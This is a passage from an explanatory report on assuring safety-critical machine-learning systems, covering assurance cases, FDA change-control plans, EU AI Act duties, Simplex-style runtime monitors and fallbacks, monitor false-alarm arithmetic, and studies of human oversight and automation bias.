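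Suppose the runway detector's developer agreed with the regulator that the average error rate must not exceed 2%. The assurance case uses three claims to support the conclusion that the detector meets this limit, and the developer checks each claim against service records. The developer finds errors by comparing the system's positions with satellite positioning.

| Claim | Threshold | Before | After the hazy season |
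|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR: error rate in clear weather | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| HAZE: error rate in haze | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| MIX: share of approaches in haze | 10% | 5% | 30% |

If all three claims hold, the average error rate can't exceed 1.9%. After the hazy season MIX is false, so the argument no longer supports the 2% limit, and the actual average is 3.7%. CLEAR and HAZE still hold, so the developer doesn't have to prove them again.

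The developer can also use the broken claim to work out what a repair must achieve. With haze on 30% of approaches, the average error rate falls to the 2% limit only if the haze error rate falls to about 4.3%. The retrained model, which halves the haze error rate to 5%, would bring the average down to 2.2%, still over the limit. The developer would have to improve the model further, restrict its use in haze or persuade the regulator to accept a higher limit.

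*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes making this routine. Engineers identify the weakest assumptions in the argument, monitor data that bear on them, assess how the data change confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system, the argument or the monitoring. Some of the updating could be automatic. For example, if traffic exceeded an assumed density, a rule could mark every part of the argument that relies on that density as unsupported. The paper is a short proposal with an aviation example and does not test the method in service.

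The method only works for claims written down in the assurance case. If the case omits insects on the lens, no indicator will measure them. Insects may still raise the error rate in clear weather enough to breach CLEAR, and the developer would then know that something is wrong but not what caused it. This is a good reason to keep a few broad indicators alongside the narrow ones.

### How many developers have a plan

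Few manufacturers have taken up the FDA's offer to authorise plans for changes in advance. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

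The researchers also looked for four elements in what was reported about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Elements missing from the public record may still be in the plans, because the FDA may hold details that the manufacturer has not published. But without those details, a hospital may be unable to find out what its supplier has permission to change.

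Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their models. The number of devices with plans is also growing. The radiology preprint found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025.

The preprint's more worrying finding is that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or set a level of drift at which the manufacturer would have to retrain. A PCCP permits changes to a device but doesn't by itself require them, and the FDA does not regard it as a deviation if a manufacturer never uses its plan. A company could therefore have an excellent plan for retraining but no arrangement for detecting when retraining is needed.

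### Do existing quality controls fill the gap?

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) asked which measurements companies use to monitor AI devices in clinical use, where the data come from, what triggers a closer evaluation and how companies respond when performance worsens. The agency observed that many devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change.

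Manufacturers replied that the FDA already has the tools it needs. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade associations AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, along with the endoscope maker Olympus, argued against a separate system for AI. They pointed to the FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. The rules require every device manufacturer to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control defective products and make improvements. Olympus added that manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

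The manufacturers are right that the FDA can expect them to monitor their products without a new law, and a second set of rules might produce more paperwork than safety. But complaints are a poor way to find a classifier's errors. If the software misses a melanoma, the patient goes home reassured, and when the cancer appears a year later, people may not connect it with the software. The quality rules also let each company decide what to measure and how bad a result must be before it acts. According to RAPS, complaint handling and feedback are among the problems FDA inspectors have noted most often under the new rules, though that finding covers all kinds of devices.

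The American Hospital Association, whose members use the devices, asked the FDA to improve its system for reporting harm. The association complained that the reporting tool offers categories such as malfunction, injury and death but no details specific to AI. A hospital that suspects drift therefore has no obvious way to report it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after they go on sale.

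Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. The provider must use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must include the monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. Where product legislation already requires monitoring, as it does for medical devices, the provider may combine that monitoring with the Act's.

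Unlike a PCCP, Article 72 explicitly requires the provider to look for problems. But it sets no error rate, sample size or deadline, so its value will depend on what providers put in their plans and whether authorities challenge weak ones. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, it will affect medical devices only from August 2028, and it does not apply directly to aircraft or cars. *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) argues that such monitoring duties could benefit patients and developers if governments enforce and fund them properly.

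### Who marks the test?

Under a PCCP, the developer proposes the test, keeps the test data, runs the evaluation and decides whether the product has passed. It also earns money from the product. Critics can fairly ask how this differs from self-certification.

Defenders answer that the regulator approved the test before anybody knew the result. This is a substantial safeguard. Because the plan already required 80% specificity, the company with the skin classifier couldn't lower the limit after seeing model A's score without going back to the FDA, even if it wanted to argue that the model's 95% sensitivity made up for its false alarms. It also couldn't drop a difficult group of patients from the test.

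The answer is weaker on who judges the results. The manufacturer records the result in its own quality system and releases the update without first sending it to the FDA. If the manufacturer later applies to make a different change, it summarises those already made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Inspectors can examine the records during a visit, but they would struggle to discover that a successful model was the fifth attempt if the company had kept no record of the other four.

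An independent body could hold the test photographs, count the attempts and tell the developer only whether each model had passed. It could replace old photographs with new ones from hospitals the developer does not choose. A computer can score 1,000 photographs in minutes, so this need not bring back the year's delay, but somebody would have to pay for the body and the doctors who label the photographs. This arrangement would also give the assessor from the first view a continuing role.

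None of this would help if the developer saw a problem in its field data and didn't report it. Even an honest developer usually learns of an error after somebody has acted on it, because it takes many cases to establish an error rate and often months to learn the right answers. A patient whose melanoma the software misses today needs the result checked before the doctor sends them home.

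## View three: an automatic monitor should check every decision

A pilot who is following a wrong position may need a check even sooner, within a second. Defenders of the third view point out that neither an assessor nor a developer can check that fast. If the runway system updates its position estimate ten times a second, a two-minute approach produces 1,200 outputs, and no person can examine each one before the next arrives. Because another program can, the defenders want a runtime monitor to check every output and a fallback to take over whenever the monitor rejects one.

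Supporters of this view value monitors for their simplicity as well as their speed. Unlike a neural network, a monitor may need only a few lines of ordinary code that compare measurements with limits. Engineers can read that code, test it at those limits and sometimes prove it correct. If the monitor and the fallback both work, the system should stay safe however badly the model performs.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

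In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly but can't prove the same of a faster one. They can still use the fast program if they prevent it from adding, removing or altering items. A checker runs through the finished list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

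Controlling a vehicle is harder, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, lets the system carry out any command as long as a simple, trusted controller could still recover afterwards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper and its use in aerospace to Sha's article "Using simplicity to control complexity" (2001). In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while the second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had then been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older one can handle.

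Engineers now call this general approach runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017, mainly for drones. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), divides a system into five parts. The table applies them to a driverless vehicle.

| Part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job but lacks the usual safety evidence | A neural network that steers and sets the speed |
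| Input manager | Checks data before the other safety parts use them | Code that compares each radar distance with earlier ones |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the system is about to leave its safe limits | Code that compares the distance ahead with the stopping distance |
| Switch | Passes on the commands of one function at a time | A link from either the network or the fallback to the brakes |
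| Recovery function (the fallback) | Keeps the system safe | Code that brakes in a straight line |

The designer still has to produce full safety evidence for the last four parts. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these parts need the assurance level that the job requires, which may be level A. Runtime assurance therefore still requires the hardest verification work, but applies it to software that engineers can understand.

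The standard also restricts the system to operating points where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can keep the system safe. For example, suppose a drone's monitor works at any height, but its only fallback is a parachute that needs 60 m to open. The drone has no protection below 60 m, so the designer must add another fallback or keep the drone above that height.

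This approach could also shorten the delay that troubled defenders of the second view. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can change the untrusted controller without repeating the safety verification, because the verification never relied on that controller. A developer could then install a retrained network without waiting a year. This benefit is limited to the hazards that the monitor covers. A monitor that only prevents collisions would not correct a network that stops at every green light. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

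### When to switch

A fallback needs time to work, so the monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash. They call a state safe only if the system can keep avoiding harm from there, given the physical limits of its controls.

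Suppose the driverless vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes respond after 0.3 s and then slow it by 5 m/s every second.

- During the delay, the vehicle travels 20 × 0.3 = 6 m.
- While braking, it travels 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m.

The vehicle needs 46 m to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 s, the vehicle could be just over 46 m away at one check and almost 2 m closer at the next, too close to stop in time. The monitor must therefore switch to braking whenever the distance is less than 48 m.

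The monitor should switch when the distance is less than *v(t + T) + v²/(2a)*, where *v* is the speed, *t* is the response delay, *T* is the checking interval and *a* is the deceleration. At 30 m/s the threshold is 102 m, more than twice the threshold at 20 m/s.

The extra 2 m is enough only if the vehicle doesn't speed up between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set such a margin from the fastest rate at which the system's state can change. If the network could accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² between checks, it would be travelling at 20.3 m/s by the next one. It would then need about 47.3 m to stop and would already have travelled 2 m, so the threshold should be 49.3 m. The designer has to allow for the worst command the network could give, even if it has never given one like it.

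For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, one formula covers every case. Engineers may not find such a formula for an aircraft that can turn, climb and descend. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the fallback from the current position and checks whether it would end safely. The simulation takes more computation during operation, and its prediction becomes more sensitive to measurement errors the further ahead it reaches.

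Both methods depend on knowing what the fallback can do. On a wet road, the same vehicle might slow by only 3 m/s every second. If the monitor still used the 48 m threshold, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at more than 12 m/s. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safe switching in general is limited by how well engineers have described the conditions from which the fallback can recover. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, propose running checks during operation instead of proving in advance that the fallback is safe. This would let designers use a more capable fallback, even another neural network, but the checks still need an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

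The designer must also decide when to return control to the network. If the monitor returns it as soon as the distance is safe again, the network may accelerate the vehicle, which could then alternate between braking and accelerating. ASTM tells designers to prevent such rapid switching. One way to do this is to require a larger distance for returning control than for taking it away.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

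The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the untrusted function is the pilot, who stays in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system then rolls the wings level and pulls up, and it returns control once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, flying nearby, told the student three times by radio to recover. The automatic system took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

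The rescue is good evidence that runtime assurance can work outside a laboratory, and that it can save someone who can't respond to warnings. One rescue can't establish how often the system intervenes unnecessarily or fails to intervene when it should. The F-16's monitor also has an easier task than a monitor for a neural network that reads images. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, using data that instruments and maps can supply, and doesn't have to check whether the pilot has interpreted a picture correctly.

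### Three ways to monitor a model that reads images

Dario and colleagues divide monitors for machine-learning models into three types, according to what each is meant to detect.

**ODD monitors** check whether the stated operating conditions hold, often with data from other sensors. For the runway detector, satellite positioning can supply the distance and approach angles, and motion sensors can supply the bank angle. If the aircraft is banked more steeply than the ODD allows, the monitor rejects the image before the model processes it. The rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them, but they cover only conditions that somebody wrote down and a sensor can measure.

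**Out-of-distribution monitors** check whether an input resembles the training data. They can detect conditions missing from the ODD, such as insects on the lens. But unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because a model may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones.

**Out-of-model-scope monitors** look for signs that a particular model is failing on a particular input. A model's "scope" is the set of inputs it gets right. Nobody can list that set in advance, so the monitor relies on indirect signs in the model's internal values or outputs. It might reject an output in which the model has low confidence, or one that places the runway far from its position a moment earlier. Many researchers call such methods out-of-distribution detection, but Dario and colleagues treat the two as distinct because an unusual internal value may come from either a strange image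 or a mistake by the model.

### Testing the monitors on runway images

The researchers built a simple monitor of each type for their runway detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, used 1,458 images of five other runways during development, and tested it on images of 79 more runways.

Their ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejected any image with a value at the extremes of the training data. For the out-of-model-scope monitor, the researchers recorded the values in the model's last internal layer when it correctly detected runways in the training images. They grouped these values and set a range around each group. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside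 these ranges.

The table gives the results as shares of all 2,212 images. Dario and colleagues call the three measures safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
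| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images, and a pilot would get no help from the system on those. About 18% of the outputs the monitors accepted were still wrong, compared with 20% without a monitor, so a pilot could trust those outputs only slightly more.

About 38% of the outputs that the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected were wrong, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the out-of-distribution monitor. Rejecting images at random would have given about 20%. Dario and colleagues note that the combined safety gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains and conclude that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because the gains from random rejection would nearly add up too.

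The ODD monitor's rejections are easier to justify. Developers have little evidence about how the model performs on images outside its ODD, which is a good reason to reject them even if the model happens to get most of them right.

The out-of-distribution monitor did better when the researchers damaged the images. It rejected every image with the strongest camera noise, on which the detector was usually wrong. In the thickest artificial fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images, and the monitor caught nearly all of these errors (28.1 percentage points). But it rejected about 95% of all the foggy images, including most of those the detector got right. This may be acceptable if such conditions are rare, but a pilot who often flies in fog would rarely be able to use the system there.

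Dario and colleagues conclude that, with the monitors, the system is still unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Their detector and monitors were simple, and better ones would probably reject fewer good outputs. But the experiment is evidence against the assumption that adding a monitor makes a model safe.

### What EASA expects outside the ODD

EASA's concept paper on machine learning treats inputs outside the design conditions as something the applicant must plan for. A sensor may fail, for example, or operating conditions may shift. The paper expects applicants to need one or more of these measures:

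- monitoring that detects when an input is outside the learned component's ODD or the whole system's operational domain
- functions that let the learned component continue to deliver its intended behaviour outside its ODD
- functions that keep operation safe when the input is outside the system's operational domain

The last two measures differ because the whole system may work in conditions the model cannot handle. Suppose the runway system's operational domain permits a 15° bank close to the runway, but the model's ODD permits only 10°. During a brief 12° bank, the system could ignore the camera and estimate the aircraft's position from its last good position and its motion sensors. At night, which is outside the system's operational domain, that estimate would not be enough. EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its intended function outside that domain, and expects monitoring, alerts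 and procedures to keep the flight safe.

EASA also acknowledges that monitoring the ODD is much harder for images than for a few numerical readings. It suggests that applicants consider out-of-distribution detectors for images, but this guidance sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. Applicants would have to justify both figures through the safety assessment.

### Why most alarms are false

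Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the model is usually right. Suppose a model makes one error in 1,000 outputs. Its monitor detects 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of the correct outputs.

| Per 100,000 outputs | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All outputs | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

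Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, about 4%, are real. The monitor is still useful, because it reduces errors from one in 1,000 outputs to about one in 9,800 of those it accepts. But it also rejects about 22 correct outputs for every wrong one.

If the model improves and the monitor stays the same, a smaller share of alarms will be real. With one model error in 10,000 outputs, the share would be below 0.5%. For half of the alarms to be real at the original error rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. In the runway experiment, about a quarter of the rejections by the three monitors together were correct, but mainly because the detector was wrong so often.

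Designers can reduce false alarms by having the system respond only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three consecutive ones would be 0.02³, or eight in a million. The real chance is higher, because consecutive camera images are similar and whatever causes a false alarm in one will probably still be there in the next. If the vehicle's monitor had to confirm an alarm at two further checks, the vehicle would also travel another 4 m in the meantime, so the threshold would rise from 48 m to 52 m.

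The effect of false alarms depends on the response to them. A person who receives many may start to ignore them, while an automatic system will carry out its fallback every time. This matters little if the fallback is to skip one image and use the next, but much more if it is to brake hard or abandon a landing.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

A monitor can only correct a model's errors if it doesn't make the same ones. In the alarm example, the monitor misses 10% of errors on average, but the missed errors may be concentrated in the conditions where the model does worst.

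In the runway experiment, the researchers blurred some images as if through frosted glass. At medium strength, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors together missed about 71% of those errors. This was probably because the blur spoiled the picture without changing its brightness, colour or edges enough to leave the normal range. With the strongest camera noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. This monitor used the detector's internal values, so Dario and colleagues suggest that noise affecting the detector also affected the monitor.

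Errors in the training data can have the same effect. If the people who labelled the images repeatedly marked a taxiway as a runway, the model would learn to do the same. An out-of-model-scope monitor built from the same labels would record the model's internal values on those images as signs of a correct detection. A pilot would then receive a wrong position and no alarm. A monitor that used satellite positioning and an airport map could catch the mistake, because it wouldn't depend on those labels.

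The monitor and the software it checks can also fail together because they share hardware. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. If all the software shares one operating system, a crash stops the trusted parts along with the untrusted one. Sha therefore requires that the trusted parts be protected from faults in the complex software, and proposes putting them on a separate programmable chip. A separate chip is a sound precaution against crashes, but it won't help if the monitor and the software it checks receive the same bad image.

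### Checking an answer without knowing it

Sha's sorting example works because checking that a list is in order is easier than sorting it. Many problems in machine perception lack this advantage. A program that could reliably tell whether a model had found the runway in an image would need to find the runway itself. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can check some systems against a second source of information, but that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

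The braking calculation has the same weakness, because it needs an accurate distance to the obstacle. Suppose the vehicle estimates this distance with a camera, and an uncalibrated new lens, the same fault as in the earlier runway example, makes the software place objects about 5% too far away. When the software reports 48 m, the obstacle is only 45.6 m away. The vehicle needs 46 m to stop, so it crashes even if the monitor's code has no errors.

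ASTM addresses this by requiring the input manager to check all data for consistency before the monitor or the fallback uses them. In the vehicle, radar could provide a second distance measurement, and the vehicle would brake if the radar and camera disagreed. This is probably the best solution where another sensor can measure the same thing, but it helps less when the model has to recognise what an object is. Radar can measure an object's distance but may not distinguish a plastic bag from a rock.

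Medical images are even harder to check. A monitor for the skin classifier can reject a blurred photograph, but it can't independently tell within milliseconds whether a mole in a sharp one is cancerous. The developer could add another classifier and refer the patient to a specialist if either one suspects melanoma. If each classifier misses 10% of melanomas and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%, but if they share half of their misses, together they miss 5%. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs are likely to share many misses, and the second would also add false alarms.

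A monitor that checks outputs one at a time can also miss that haze is becoming more common over a season, because each image may still be normal on its own.

### When the fallback is dangerous

Runtime assurance requires a safe fallback. A road vehicle or a hovering drone can often stop, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it might circle in a clear area. Circling needs fuel and empty airspace, and the aeroplane must still land eventually.

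A fallback that protects against one hazard can create another. Suppose the driverless vehicle brakes because of a false alarm while a car is following 20 m behind at the same speed. The car's driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard. The car travels 30 m before it begins to slow, so it hits the vehicle in front. The monitor correctly calculated that the vehicle could stop before the supposed obstacle, but it did not account for the car behind.

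If a fallback fails to keep a system within its limits, ASTM classes this as a failure of the whole arrangement. Where several fallbacks are available, it requires a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the one with the lowest risk. For example, the braking vehicle might slow gently if it detects a car close behind and the obstacle is still far enough away. However, each extra choice weakens the main reason to trust the safety software, which is its simplicity.

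The alarm figures can help us decide whether a fallback is worthwhile. Suppose they apply to whole landing approaches, and every alarm leads to a go-around. The monitor then triggers 2,088 go-arounds to prevent 90 errors, or about 23 for each error prevented. It therefore makes flying safer only if acting on a wrong position is more than 23 times as dangerous as going around. This is plausible in low cloud, when a pilot who can't see the ground may trust the display and crash, but much less plausible on a clear day, when the pilot can see that the display is wrong and ignore it.

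The threshold should therefore depend on who or what acts on the output. The runway system in EASA's example only informs the pilot, so when an image is doubtful it can withhold the position and leave the pilot to fly the approach by eye. ASTM's standard also allows a person to act as the fallback. Relying on a person avoids an unnecessary automatic manoeuvre, but it assumes that the person is ready to take over, which the F-16 student could not do because he was unconscious.

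## View four: the human operator should validate before the system acts

Defenders of the fourth view want a person to take over when the machine fails, and preferably to check its output before it has any physical effect. This reverses the roles in the F-16 system, which takes over when the pilot fails.

The best argument for this view is that a person knows things the sensors don't. Suppose a pilot hears on the radio that a lorry has broken down on the runway. The detector may still locate the runway perfectly, and a monitor may accept every output, because neither receives radio messages. Similarly, a doctor can ask whether a mole has changed since the spring, while the skin classifier has only one photograph. The operator can use such facts even if nobody foresaw them when writing the ODD.

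A person can also answer for a decision. An authority can question a pilot and withdraw their licence, so the pilot has an incentive to be careful, which a neural network lacks. A person can refuse to go ahead for a reason no programmer thought of. Patients seem to want this protection. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist, the doctor who examines the gut with a camera, needed to oversee the AI.

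Regulators also give some weight to human checking. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its job) if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". Suppose a maintenance firm uses a model to find cracks in photographs of turbine blades. If an inspector examines every photograph as carefully as before, the firm isn't relying on the model. Most of the labour saving comes from having the inspector look only at the photographs the model flags, but then nobody has verified the rest, and the tool should be qualified.

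### Who has authority at each level

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper classifies AI systems partly by how authority is divided between the system and its user. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other's approval.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | The runway display |
| 1B | Supports the user's choice of action | Full | A suggested radio frequency |
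| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to override after an alert | Limited | A drone in a fleet with one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A drone that nobody supervises |

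The level reflects the most the system can do, so a designer can't claim 1A for an automatic landing system just because pilots mostly use it as a display. If in doubt, the applicant should choose the higher level.

EASA gives the user full authority at both 1B and 2A, but the user's task can change from approving an action to vetoing one. A suggested radio frequency isn't set unless the pilot accepts it, whereas an automatic landing goes ahead unless the pilot intervenes, even if the pilot is distracted. This change doesn't apply to every 2A system, because the level also includes systems that carry out a decision the pilot has already made.

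At 3A, the supervisor waits for an alert, so they can correct only the errors that trigger one, and many alerts may be false. They would also have to make sense of a flight they had not been following.

Hospitals use different terms for a similar division. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a person as "in the loop" if they review an output before deciding whether to use it, and "on the loop" if the AI acts first and staff review selected actions afterwards. The later review may let staff repair a mistake, but nobody has validated the action before the AI takes it.

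An operator can be accountable for decisions without having full authority over them. EASA says the user remains accountable for operations throughout Level 2, although at 2B the user has only partial authority. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns organisations not to make clinicians accountable without giving them the means to exercise that accountability. The same warning applies to a pilot who must answer for a virtual co-pilot's decisions.

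### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, says the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

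- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Article 26 adds that deployers must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

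These duties let people review decisions but mostly don't require them to approve each one. The exception in Article 14 is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for policing and border control.

Article 14, like the Act's other high-risk duties, does not yet apply, and it will apply to aviation only through aviation's own rules. For Level 3 systems, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight in EASA's Proposed Issue 03, both intended to satisfy Article 14. In "remote oversight", a person intervenes after an alert. In "delegated oversight", an independent automatic system does the monitoring instead of a person. Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 14, which refers to oversight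 by "natural persons", and it is closer to the third view than to the fourth.

### Time to judge

A review validates a decision only if the reviewer could tell if it was wrong and stop the system from acting on it. The reviewer therefore needs time, competence, information that doesn't come from the model, and the power to refuse without penalty.

A light aircraft flying at 35 m/s covers the last 2,000 m to the runway in 57 seconds. The pilot can't approve ten position estimates a second but can compare the display with the view every few seconds. If noticing and checking a discrepancy takes five seconds, the aircraft travels 175 m in that time. The pilot has enough time for this during most of the approach, but a check that starts at 280 m, the closest distance in the runway detector's ODD, ends only 105 m before the threshold.

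Drivers often have less time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. Drivers with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds. The median was about 6 seconds when they had been reading. At 20 m/s, the driverless vehicle in the braking example would travel 92 m in 4.6 seconds, twice the distance it needs to stop.

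Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device. But a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead, so a fast takeover is not evidence of good judgement. It is reasonable to rely on a driver to take over at a motorway exit that the car announces a minute in advance, but much less reasonable to rely on one for emergency braking, as Uber relied on the safety driver in its fatal 2018 crash.

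### Information independent of the model

The pilot's view through the window doesn't depend on the camera's lens or the training labels. In clear weather the pilot can probably see that the aircraft is on the centreline when the display places it 35 m to the left. But few people can distinguish 2,000 m from 2,100 m by eye, so without satellite positioning the pilot would probably miss the distance error caused by the replacement lens. If the developer extended the system to low cloud, where it would be most useful, the pilot would have nothing outside to compare with the display.

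Reviewers may also fail to use independent information in front of them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these grades were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

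| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists had the whole image and could have ignored the suggestion. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that a second opinion loses much of its independence if the reviewer sees the first one beforehand. It doesn't establish how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in a clinic, where a usable product should be wrong on far fewer than 30% of images.

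### Competence, and how to keep it

Article 14 relies partly on making people aware of automation bias. A 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests that awareness is not enough. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, and a randomly chosen half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who received error-free advice. Without an untrained group, we can't tell how much the training helped, but it clearly didn't eliminate automation bias.

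Reviewers may also become worse at the task they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The study compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after. Doctors carried out all 1,443 colonoscopies in the comparison without the software.

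Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point difference is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the study compared two periods rather than randomising exposure to AI, so differences in patients or workload may account for some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have got used to searching less actively.

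TechTarget's *Survey* (2026) reports that 74% of 355 doctors and nurses expected loss of skill to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI. The survey measures opinion, and its publisher sells clinical information products, but the finding is consistent with the Polish result.

The runway pilot starts out competent to judge an approach by eye, because pilots learn to land that way. To stay competent, the pilot should regularly fly approaches with the display off. The pilot also needs to know how the system fails, since someone who has never heard of the lens problem has little reason to check the distance.

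### Power to refuse without penalty

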